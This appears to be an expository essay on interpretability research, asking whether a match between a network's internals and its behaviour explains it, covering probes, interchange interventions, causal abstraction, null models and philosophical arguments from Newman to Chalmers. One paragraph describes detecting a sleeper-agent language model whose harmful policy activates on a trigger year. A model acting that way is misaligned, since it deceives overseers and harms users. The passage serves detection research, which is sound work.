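# Whether a Match Between a Model's Internals and Its Behaviour Needs Explaining

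## What is matched with what, and how is a match established?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers set the weights of a modern network through a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure starts from random values and adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs on many examples come close to the wanted ones. The trained network may translate texts or answer questions very well, yet its makers can read every weight and still not know how it does so. Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to find out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe its subject as what models learn and why they behave as they do.

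Most findings in the field show that something inside a network is systematically related to what the network does. For example, a direction in the network's internal numbers may track whether a statement is true, or a chain of internal steps may parallel the steps of a simple algorithm. Such a relation is a match, or correspondence, between states inside the model and either the model's outputs or the steps of an algorithm proposed as a description of the model.

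Some researchers and philosophers hold that a well-tested match already explains the behaviour, while others regard the match as one more fact that needs an explanation. Similar disputes arose in the history of science about theories that fitted the observations long before anybody knew why. The answer depends largely on how a researcher establishes the match, because the word "match" covers results of very different strength.

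### A network small enough to follow by hand

When a network runs, each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers that reach it. The network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with the input. The units between the input and the output form the hidden layers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a toy network whose activations can all be computed by hand. Its task comes from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects, say two diamonds and two faces, and judges whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not been shown to.

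An obvious algorithm for the task compares the members of each pair and then compares the two results. With four inputs $A_1,\dots,A_4$, each 0 or 1, it has three steps:

$$B_1=[A_1=A_2],\qquad B_2=[A_3=A_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2].$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Engineers call a gate that performs this comparison an XNOR gate.

The network has four inputs $x_1,\dots,x_4$, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output $y$. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(n)=\max(0,n)$, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, its units compute

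$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), & h_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\\
h_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4), & h_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3),\\
k_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4), & k_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),\\
k_3&=h_1+h_2, & k_4&=h_3+h_4,\\
y&=\mathrm{ReLU}(k_1+k_2-0.99\,k_3-0.99\,k_4).
\end{aligned}
$$

An output of 0 counts as the answer 1 ("the relations agree"), and anything above 0 counts as the answer 0. For inputs of 0 and 1, the sum $h_1+h_2$ is 0 when the first pair is the same and 1 when it differs, and $h_3+h_4$ does the same for the second pair. If exactly one pair differs, $y=1-0.99=0.01$. In all other cases $y=0$, so the network is right on all sixteen inputs. Both 0.99 weights must be negative, even where they are printed without a sign, because with $+0.99$ the input $(1,0,1,0)$ would give 1.98, which is a wrong answer.

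Many procedures, including a lookup table, produce the same sixteen answers, so none of this shows yet that the network uses the three-step algorithm.

### Reading a property off the activations

The weakest grade of match concerns information. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest, records the activations $h$ at some layer, and then fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that

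$$\hat y=g(Wh+b)$$

predicts the label as well as possible, where $g$ converts the raw score into a prediction. This is a linear probe; a nonlinear one inserts further layers of its own between the activations and the prediction. The measured quantity is accuracy on inputs that the probe has not seen.

In the toy network, a linear probe on the first hidden layer for "the first pair is the same" would score 100%, since $h_1+h_2$ gives the answer directly. When the first two inputs differ, a probe for which is larger would also score 100%, since $h_1=1$ means that $x_1$ is larger and $h_2=1$ means that $x_2$ is. But the network doesn't use this second property, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ enter the next layer only as a sum. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

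Barez and colleagues list this among several ways a good score can mislead. A probe may also pick up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech, and a powerful enough probe can do well by exploiting noise. Hewitt and Liang proposed a partial remedy in 2019. They train a second probe of the same kind on a control task with random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. The difference, which they call selectivity, indicates how much of the success comes from the probe's capacity to learn arbitrary labels, but not whether the network uses what the probe has found.

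For some purposes that hardly matters. One experiment in the same survey concerns a sleeper agent, a language model with a harmful policy that stays dormant until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues took short scripted exchanges in which an assistant either affirms or denies that it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. The model's activations, projected onto the resulting direction, separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. (The AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random untriggered one.) The researchers attribute this to the large distance between the triggered and untriggered activations, which many other directions would also separate. The detector is an excellent alarm, but it shows almost nothing about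 how the trigger leads to the harmful policy.

### Changing the activations

To learn whether a state matters for the output, one has to change the state. Ablation overwrites the activations of some chosen components with a fixed value, usually zero or their average, and lets the rest of the computation run on. Activation patching overwrites them with values recorded on another input. If $M$ is a score computed from the output, such as the margin by which a language model prefers the right next word to a wrong one, then the effect of components $S$ on input $x$ is

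$$s_S(x)=M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde h$ the replacement activations. From the same ingredients Barez and colleagues define a necessity score, the fraction of performance that disappears when the researcher overwrites $S$, and a sufficiency score, the fraction that survives when the researcher overwrites everything *except* $S$.

In the toy network, setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero lowers accuracy from sixteen out of sixteen to eight, which is the level of guessing, so these two units matter. But setting $h_3$ and $h_4$ to zero has the same effect on accuracy, and so does setting all four to zero. A researcher who knew only the accuracy therefore could not tell which units carry the verdict on which pair.

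The result also depends on the replacement value. Zero encodes "same" in this network, so it is not a neutral choice. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their average over the sixteen inputs, 0.25 each, makes the network answer as if the first pair always differed. Accuracy is again eight out of sixteen, but the errors now fall on exactly the inputs that the network answered correctly under zero ablation.

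A refinement called amnesic probing joins the two techniques. The researcher trains a probe for a property, takes the direction $w$ along which it reads the property, and deletes that direction from the activations:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If deleting information lowers a model's performance, that information contributed to the performance. This procedure works in the case where the probe failed. The direction that encodes which of the first two inputs is larger is $w=(1,-1,0,0)$, and deleting it turns the activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both into $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Their sum is unchanged, so no output changes. Deleting the direction that encodes sameness, $(1,1,0,0)$, makes the sum zero and half of the answers wrong.

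Deletion seldom gives such clean results in a large model. It may leave traces of the property behind or damage other information that shares the direction. An unchanged output does not prove that the model ignores the property, because a second copy elsewhere may take over. Barez and colleagues report that an isolated circuit, meaning a subset of components that together produce some behaviour, typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour, and that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

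### Lining up an algorithm with the network

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. To establish the strongest grade of match, researchers need a hypothesis about what the component does, consisting of an explicit algorithm and a claim about which units of the network play the role of which variable.

A post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. Given 1, 3 and 5, this algorithm produces an intermediate sum of 4 and a result of 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, it produces an intermediate sum of 9 and a result of 15. If the 4 in the first run is replaced with the 9 from the second, the result becomes $9+5=14$. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations of the units that supposedly hold the intermediate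 sum from the second run into the first. If the network outputs 14, the hypothesis has passed one test. The test is rather severe because 14 is not the correct answer for either input.

This operation is called an interchange intervention. The model runs on one input, the base, with activations copied from its run on another input, the source. The procedure is the same as activation patching, except that the algorithm determines in advance what each swap should produce.

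In the hypothesis for the toy network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ together correspond to the variable $B_1$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$, and the output $y$ to $C$. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues read $B_1$ as 1 when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, this happens only if both are zero. In one example, the base input is $(1,1,0,0)$ and the source input is $(1,0,0,0)$.

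| Run | $h_1,\dots,h_4$ | $k_1,\dots,k_4$ | $y$ | Network's answer | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base $(1,1,0,0)$ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | $B_1=1,\ B_2=1,\ C=1$ |
| Source $(1,0,0,0)$ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | $B_1=0,\ B_2=1,\ C=0$ |
| Base, with $h_1,h_2$ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | $B_1$ set to 0, $B_2=1,\ C=0$ |
| Other base $(1,1,1,0)$ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | $B_1=1,\ B_2=0,\ C=0$ |
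| Other base, with $h_1,h_2$ from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | $B_1$ set to 0, $B_2=0,\ C=1$ |

After the swap, the network's answer changes from 1 to 0, as the algorithm predicts. This is weak evidence on its own, because base and source agree in their last two inputs. The swap therefore reproduces the source run exactly, and a network that simply carried its final answer in $h_1$ and $h_2$ would also have passed. The last two rows of the table are a harder test. The base and source answers there are both 0, but the algorithm predicts 1 for the combination, and the network's output matches that prediction. A common patching score, the share of the difference between base output and source output that the patch recovers, is undefined here because that difference is zero, so we need the algorithm's prediction to see that the result is significant.

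The swap also bears on when an internal state counts as a representation. Geiger and colleagues, following Harding, require that the state carries information about a property, that the system uses that information in its task, and that the state can be wrong about the property. A probe provides evidence on the first requirement and an intervention on the second. The swapped run gives a small example of the third, misrepresentation, because the units $h_1$ and $h_2$ hold the code for "different" while the first two inputs are the same, and the error passes through to the answer.

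One swap proves little, so researchers perform many and report the share that comes out right. This is the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a single variable of the algorithm, the case that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) sets out, it can be written as follows. Let $X$ be the set of inputs, $V$ the variable, $\Pi$ the units assigned to it, $N_{\Pi\leftarrow s}(b)$ the output of the network on base $b$ when $\Pi$ holds the activations from source $s$, and $A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ the output of the algorithm after the same swap. Then

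$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b\in X}\sum_{s\in X}\Big[\tau\big(N_{\Pi\leftarrow s}(b)\big)=A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\Big].$$

The alignment map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. In the toy case it turns $y=0$ into 1 and $y=0.01$ into 0. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the general version, which swaps $k$ variables at once from $k$ sources and so averages over $|X|^{k+1}$ combinations.

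The toy network has sixteen inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source for $B_1$. It passes on all of them, which gives an IIA of 100%, and the IIA is also 100% for $B_2$ and for both variables together. A lower IIA should be compared with the score of a component that does nothing. Suppose we add a spare unit with no connection to the output and assign it to $B_1$. Swapping its value changes nothing, so the network keeps its base answer. That is the predicted answer whenever base and source agree about the first pair, which happens half of the time, so the spare unit would have an IIA of 50%.

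High accuracy on the task does not guarantee a high IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right output on all four of its possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each can be tested on sixteen ordered pairs of inputs, for thirty-two swaps in total. The network and the algorithm give different outputs on six of these swaps, so the IIA is 81.25%. The network's solution is correct but only partly follows the proposed steps.

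### The exact relation, and how much translation it allows

IIA measures the approach to an ideal, causal abstraction, which is the relation that holds when interventions on a network and on a simpler algorithm have the same effects under a translation between them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer it as a theoretical foundation for the whole enterprise of finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network. Call the network $L$, for low level, and the algorithm $H$, for high level. Besides $\tau$ the definition needs a second map, $\omega$, which pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. The condition is that for every admitted intervention $i$

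$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. The two descriptions therefore agree about what happens and about what would happen under any of the allowed interventions. In constructive abstraction, the simplest form of this relation, each variable of the algorithm has its own separate group of network units, with some units left over, and $\tau$ computes each variable's value from its group. The toy network has this form because Geiger, Harding and Icard built it that way.

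Trained networks do not usually keep each variable in its own group of units. *Causal Abstraction* gives a small example, a model whose two hidden units hold its two inputs in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. Both inputs are fully present, but each unit holds a mixture of them, so swapping one unit's value partly changes both. Rotating the coordinates back makes each axis correspond to one input again. Something similar happened when researchers trained a real network on the task with the two pairs. According to Geiger and colleagues, the researchers could not find groups of units that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$, but the algorithm fitted after a rotation of the space spanned by a hidden layer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the same method to Alpaca, a language model, assigning each variable of the algorithm to a subspace of a rotated layer.

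In these studies, the strongest grade of match depends on a rotation that researchers don't know beforehand and must search for with a separate training procedure. This is a weakness because a more flexible search finds better matches but can also overfit the inputs used in the search. How much flexibility to allow is unsettled. Linear maps such as rotations are the common choice, but Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks whose internal code is plainly nonlinear, which a researcher restricted to rotations would miss. The score also depends on which inputs are included in $X$ and which algorithm researchers thought to test.

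### Four questions behind one "why"

Suppose, then, that a match has passed such tests. Someone may still ask why it holds, and may mean any of four things.

The question can express a doubt that there is anything to explain, since the method might have produced a match whatever the network was like. Control tasks address this doubt for probes. The same doubt applies to learned alignment maps because, as Barez and colleagues note, a sufficiently complex map can make even a network with random weights fit an algorithm.

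The questioner may instead accept the match and ask how the internal state produces the output. In the toy network, we can trace the path. The second layer takes the sums $h_1+h_2$ and $h_3+h_4$ and computes the difference between them in both directions. If the sums are equal, both differences are zero, nothing positive reaches the output, and $y=0$. If just one of the sums is 1, one of the differences is 1, and the weights of $-0.99$ reduce it to 0.01, which is still above zero. For a large language model, a similar explanation would have to cover many layers, and the swap experiments that establish the match do not provide it by themselves.

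A further question is why the network came to have this structure, when other structures would have given the same answers. The toy network has it because three people wrote down the weights. For a trained network, the explanation would have to refer to the data and the training procedure. Geiger and colleagues mention suggestive evidence that networks first store particular answers and later replace them with algorithmic methods, at about the time they begin to handle new cases.

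A match is always found on tested inputs, so the remaining question is why it should extend to untested ones. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has passed the task with shapes and faces and then meets pairs of arrows pointing up or down. If the child really follows the three-step algorithm, they only have to learn to recognise the new objects and can make the comparisons as before. Failure would suggest that the internal state never stood for sameness in general. There is some evidence that matches in language models can extend to new inputs. In a study by Huang and colleagues that the paper cites, researchers who had located the relevant variables could better predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as comparing a price with two limits when the price was in an unfamiliar currency.

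Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. In the toy network, nobody had to search for an alignment map, we can work out by arithmetic how the hidden units produce the output, and there is a record of where the weights came from. But the units accept any real number, and the sixteen inputs tested above contain only zeros and ones, so we would need a separate calculation to find out whether the match holds for other inputs.

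### Two positions

On one view, a well-tested match leaves nothing more to explain about the behaviour it covers. This view comes from the interventionist account of explanation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed most fully. On that account, explaining something means identifying what made a difference to it and being able to say what would have happened had things been different. A causal abstraction does both in terms people can understand, and it shows where to intervene. Geiger and colleagues come close to this view. They find it hard to imagine what more anyone could demand when the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

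On Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, a circuit can match the three-step algorithm under a suitable translation even if it computes the final answer to the two-pair task in a single step from all four inputs. The circuit separately computes whether the first pair is the same, but that result never reaches the output. Setting $B_1$ in this circuit requires replacing the function that computes the final answer, which seems very different from adjusting an intermediate result. They are nevertheless inclined to count the circuit as an implementation of the algorithm. They attribute the widespread feeling that it does not *really* follow those steps to intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

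The other view starts from those intuitions and treats the match as a result that needs its own explanation. Geiger and colleagues supply part of the case for it, since they think researchers almost never want to understand just one delimited behaviour. Researchers observe a small sample of what a system does, they want to know how it will behave after further training, and the tasks that interest them have no sharp boundaries. Geiger and colleagues argue that these purposes require understanding how the system learns, and that a true claim that it implements an algorithm is not enough. A more demanding version of the view holds that the match needs explaining even if no practical purpose requires it. On this version, if the states of a network that nobody designed follow the steps of a simple algorithm through thousands of swaps, there must be some reason why, and the record of the swaps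 does not contain it.

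## Can a match be found where there is nothing to find?

A match can be found where there is nothing to find, sometimes with a perfect score. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers put no limit on the alignment map, they can match a network with any algorithm that solves the same task. They also trained maps that matched an algorithm with language models whose weights were still random. Both results bear on the first of the four "why" questions, whether the method would have produced a match for any network.

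### The theorem

The theorem concerns interchange interventions in which researchers apply a reversible function $\phi$ to a layer's activations before the swap and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to the result afterwards. In the studies described so far, $\phi$ was a rotation. The theorem allows $\phi$ to be any reversible function, however complicated, and rests on five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
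2. No layer merges two inputs, so each input leaves its own distinct pattern of activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the design behind current language models, almost surely has this property when its weights are random, if one ignores rounding.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
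5. The network already gives the right answer on every input.

The fifth assumption is easy to miss because Sutter and colleagues summarise the theorem as applying to any network and any algorithm. But the theorem doesn't cover a network with random weights, because such a network gets most answers wrong. The evidence on random networks comes entirely from experiments.

The earlier example of a network that adds three numbers illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the network never forms the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 3, 5, some layer still has a pattern of activations that no other input produces. So $\phi$ can turn this pattern into coordinates that each identify the whole input. The first two coordinates, for example, might be two different code numbers for (1, 3, 5). There are enough code numbers for this because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are uncountable.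 The researcher now declares that the first coordinate stands for "the sum of the first two numbers". One can work out 4 from it, as one can work out anything else about the input.

Next, the researcher replaces the first coordinate with its value from the run on 4, 5, 6. The result has the code for (4, 5, 6) in first place and the code for (1, 3, 5) in second place. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the researcher is still free to choose which activations $\phi^{-1}$ maps it to. The researcher, not the network, computes the algorithm's prediction, $9+5=14$, and then defines $\phi^{-1}$ so that this combination becomes some pattern of activations from which the network answers 14. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. Small changes to the pattern don't change the answer, so uncountably many patterns will do. That is enough to give every combination its own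 pattern, which keeps $\phi$ reversible. The same construction works layer by layer, and every swap comes out as the algorithm predicts.

The second assumption matters because a layer that discards information can rule out some algorithms. The toy network for the two-pair task violates this assumption, since its first hidden layer has $h_1=h_2=0$ whether the first two inputs are both 0 or both 1. This rules out an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer in one step from the copy and the other three inputs. After a swap in that layer, the network's output can depend only on the hidden activations of the base and the source. These determine the algorithm's prediction only if the first two inputs differ in both runs, which happens for a quarter of all base-source pairs. In the remaining cases the prediction is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no map on that layer, however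 complex, can get an IIA above $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12=62.5\%$.

### Can anyone find such a map?

An existence proof doesn't show whether a training procedure would find the map. Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map: the identity map, which leaves single units as they are; an orthogonal linear map, which is a rotation or reflection; and a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

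Their first task was again the two-pair task, which they called hierarchical equality. Each of the four objects was now a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network had three layers of sixteen units and got over 99% of answers right. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm that compares each pair separately was good in the early layers but much worse in the third. With the non-linear map, it was nearly perfect in all three. A researcher who used only linear maps would have concluded that the two separate verdicts are present early and hard to find later, but the results from the non-linear map don't support that conclusion. The team then tested the same network before any training, and the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer in the best of five runs.

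The exception was the algorithm that copies the first object and computes the rest in one step, whose IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since the first object's identity does seem to be present in the hidden activations. Until someone trains a larger map, the experiments fall well short of showing that "any algorithm" can be matched to the model.

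The second task used real language models. In indirect object identification, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the receiver. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models released with snapshots from their training, and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable weights).

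With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. Oddly, their IIA was lower after training than before. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information in them harder for the map to extract.

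A network that cannot do the task can score 100%, presumably because the score counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map is free to push the activations towards the right name. As Sutter and colleagues point out, the definition of causal abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of the random models. A researcher can easily rule out all of these matches by running the network without a swap and comparing its answers with the algorithm's. But a trained network that answers correctly will pass this check, so the check doesn't help in the case the theorem covers.

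Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model at different stages of training. The model starts to learn the task at about step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers gives a nearly perfect match at every stage, including the start. Maps with one or two layers reach a perfect match only as training goes on. The linear map comes close only at the end, and its score rises roughly in step with the model's accuracy. So the map needed for a good match gets simpler as the model learns. This looks like evidence that training adds something to the network that a simple map can find. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Without the restriction to linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

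### The dead salmon and the null model

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon into a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity was significantly related to the emotions in the pictures. The team had tested so many spots, without correcting for the number of tests, that some were bound to pass by chance.

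*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several of the correlations passed the usual threshold of significance. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences with better than trivial accuracy. The researchers call this the easy case, because the usual correction for running many tests should remove the correlations.

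The harder cases need a null model, a comparison system that researchers know to lack the mechanism they are looking for. The proposed test runs the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T^{(b)}$ the score on the copy numbered $b$, then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where # counts the copies that do at least as well as the trained network. With twenty copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

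When the test was applied to ordinary, trained BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random copies, probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In a third experiment, probes on a Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the null model kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors with which the model first encodes its input) and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings and differed clearly from the null model in the last layers.

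The trained layers may still contain the information, but much of what a probe finds was already in the words and is still there after they pass through random layers. Comparing the trained network with the null model helps separate what training added from what the input supplied. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomise the labels instead of the network, and Arora and colleagues have since applied that idea to alignment maps.

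Null models have also raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers or another language model then write descriptions of the features. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that features from random transformers got interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. So an intelligible description of a feature is poor evidence that training produced the feature.

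The test limits spurious matches but does not eliminate them. The formula guarantees that a random network passes at the 5% level no more than one time in twenty, and a researcher who tries many layers and algorithms needs to correct for those extra attempts as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore goes too far when it claims that no spurious matches can remain with fully randomised weights. The test also cannot detect a real match when the map is powerful enough for every random copy to score 100%. This happens with the eight-layer map on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where $\hat p=1$ even if the trained model follows the algorithm exactly.

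### Too many explanations of a network that works

Unlike a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, a trained network that solves its task has something in it to find, but researchers may find too many explanations that fit its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports how many there are in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers deleted parts of the network in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still gave every answer correctly. For each circuit they listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates, and found 535.8 readings on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network, testing two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could in principle implement.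 Both fitted, with 159 different assignments of variables to units, each with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the counts, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

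These counts are less alarming than they look, because the researchers count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in a unit that hardly matters. But double counting cannot explain why two different algorithms both reached 100% in the same small network.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence singles out one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations and treats a lack of identifiability as the deepest of four failures. The others are estimation error, where a result depends on the sample or on a missing correction; misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly; and a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, as when they show that a probe can decode a concept and conclude that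 the network computes it. The random BERT experiment combined estimation error with such a mismatch. Better statistics would have helped there, but they would not help researchers choose among 159 perfect assignments.

The proposed remedy is to state in advance what one is trying to estimate. A researcher specifies a distribution $\mu$ over questions $q$ about the network, a set $\mathcal E$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

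$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to }q,\ e\text{'s answer to }q)\big],$$

and the explanation is identifiable if just one member of $\mathcal E$ has the smallest error. IIA is a special case. It equals $1-L_\mu$ when the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong prediction counts as one error.

The number of explanations that fit a network can depend on which tests a researcher runs. Suppose a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The network still gives the right answers if a researcher deletes just one of the units, so three circuits fit perfectly: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. A researcher who prefers small circuits would discard the only complete description and have no basis for choosing between the other two. But if the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input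 is 0, the network outputs 1, which the circuit containing only $B$ fails to predict. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit containing only $A$, leaving the circuit that contains both units.

The problem here is overdetermination, where several pathways in the network each suffice for the behaviour, and it calls for more varied interventions. Underspecification, where the permitted explanations are so flexible that many of them fit the data, calls for a smaller set $\mathcal E$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates underspecification mainly with probes and overdetermination mainly with causal methods. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues does not fit this division. It concerns a causal method, but the map in the proof passes every swap of the same kind, so the remedy is to restrict the map rather than to add more swaps.

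Stating the estimand lets readers see that a researcher tested two algorithms out of 56, and see which additional questions could rule out a rival. It does not, by itself, remove any spurious match.

### Coins, rocks and walls

Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone tried to interpret neural networks. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics can give us knowledge only of the structure of the world behind our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that someone who knew only this structure would know almost nothing about the world.

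His point is simple to demonstrate. Take a family of four and any four coins. Pair each coin with a person, and define a relation among the coins that holds between two of them whenever the first person is a parent of the second. The coins now have exactly the structure of the family. In general, if a set $S$ carries a relation $R$ and $f$ pairs its members one-to-one with the members of a set $S'$, then

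$$R'=\{(f(x),f(y)) : (x,y)\in R\}$$

gives $S'$ the same structure. So the claim that some relation with a certain structure exists among a collection of things says nothing about the collection except how many things it contains. To say more, one has to specify which relations count, and knowledge of structure alone cannot supply that. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

Hilary Putnam applied similar reasoning to computation in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose an abstract machine alternates between two states for seven steps, ABABABA, and a rock is observed for seven minutes. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states in successive minutes, $s_1,\dots,s_7$, are all different. If A is defined as "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$", then the rock has run the machine's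 program. For systems with inputs and outputs, the argument shows only that anything with the right outward behaviour implements every machine that shares this behaviour. The theorem about networks has the same limit, since its fifth assumption is that the network already gives the right answers.

John Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the molecules in the wall behind him move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements must have the same formal structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation, one that included causes and what would have happened otherwise, might block this result. But he thought the more important point was that computation is something an observer assigns to a physical system.

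David Chalmers worked out the stricter definition in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam's description covers only what the rock did, not what it would have done from a different starting state. A real implementation must also behave correctly in situations that did not arise, and interchange interventions test this sort of claim. But Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak. Any system with a part that never repeats a state, like a clock, and a part that stays where it is set, like a dial, implements every simple automaton without inputs. He therefore also required the machine's state to consist of several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system. These parts must affect each other in the right way in every combination of their states. Ten two-valued components have 1,024 combinations, and a rock has practically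 no chance of getting them all right.

Causal abstraction in its simplest form meets Chalmers's demand, because each variable has its own group of units. The non-linear version meets it only formally. The coordinates that $\phi$ produces are separate and respond correctly to every combination of swaps, but each may depend on all the units in the layer. Chalmers's defence works as long as something other than the map determines what counts as a part. Newman had encountered the same difficulty with relations.

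### Restricting the map and asking for new cases

The restriction to linear maps is an attempt to settle the question. It blocks the construction in the proof, because a rotation has few adjustable numbers (120 for a layer of sixteen units) and cannot send every unnatural combination of coordinates wherever the researcher needs it. The proof therefore no longer guarantees that every algorithm fits.

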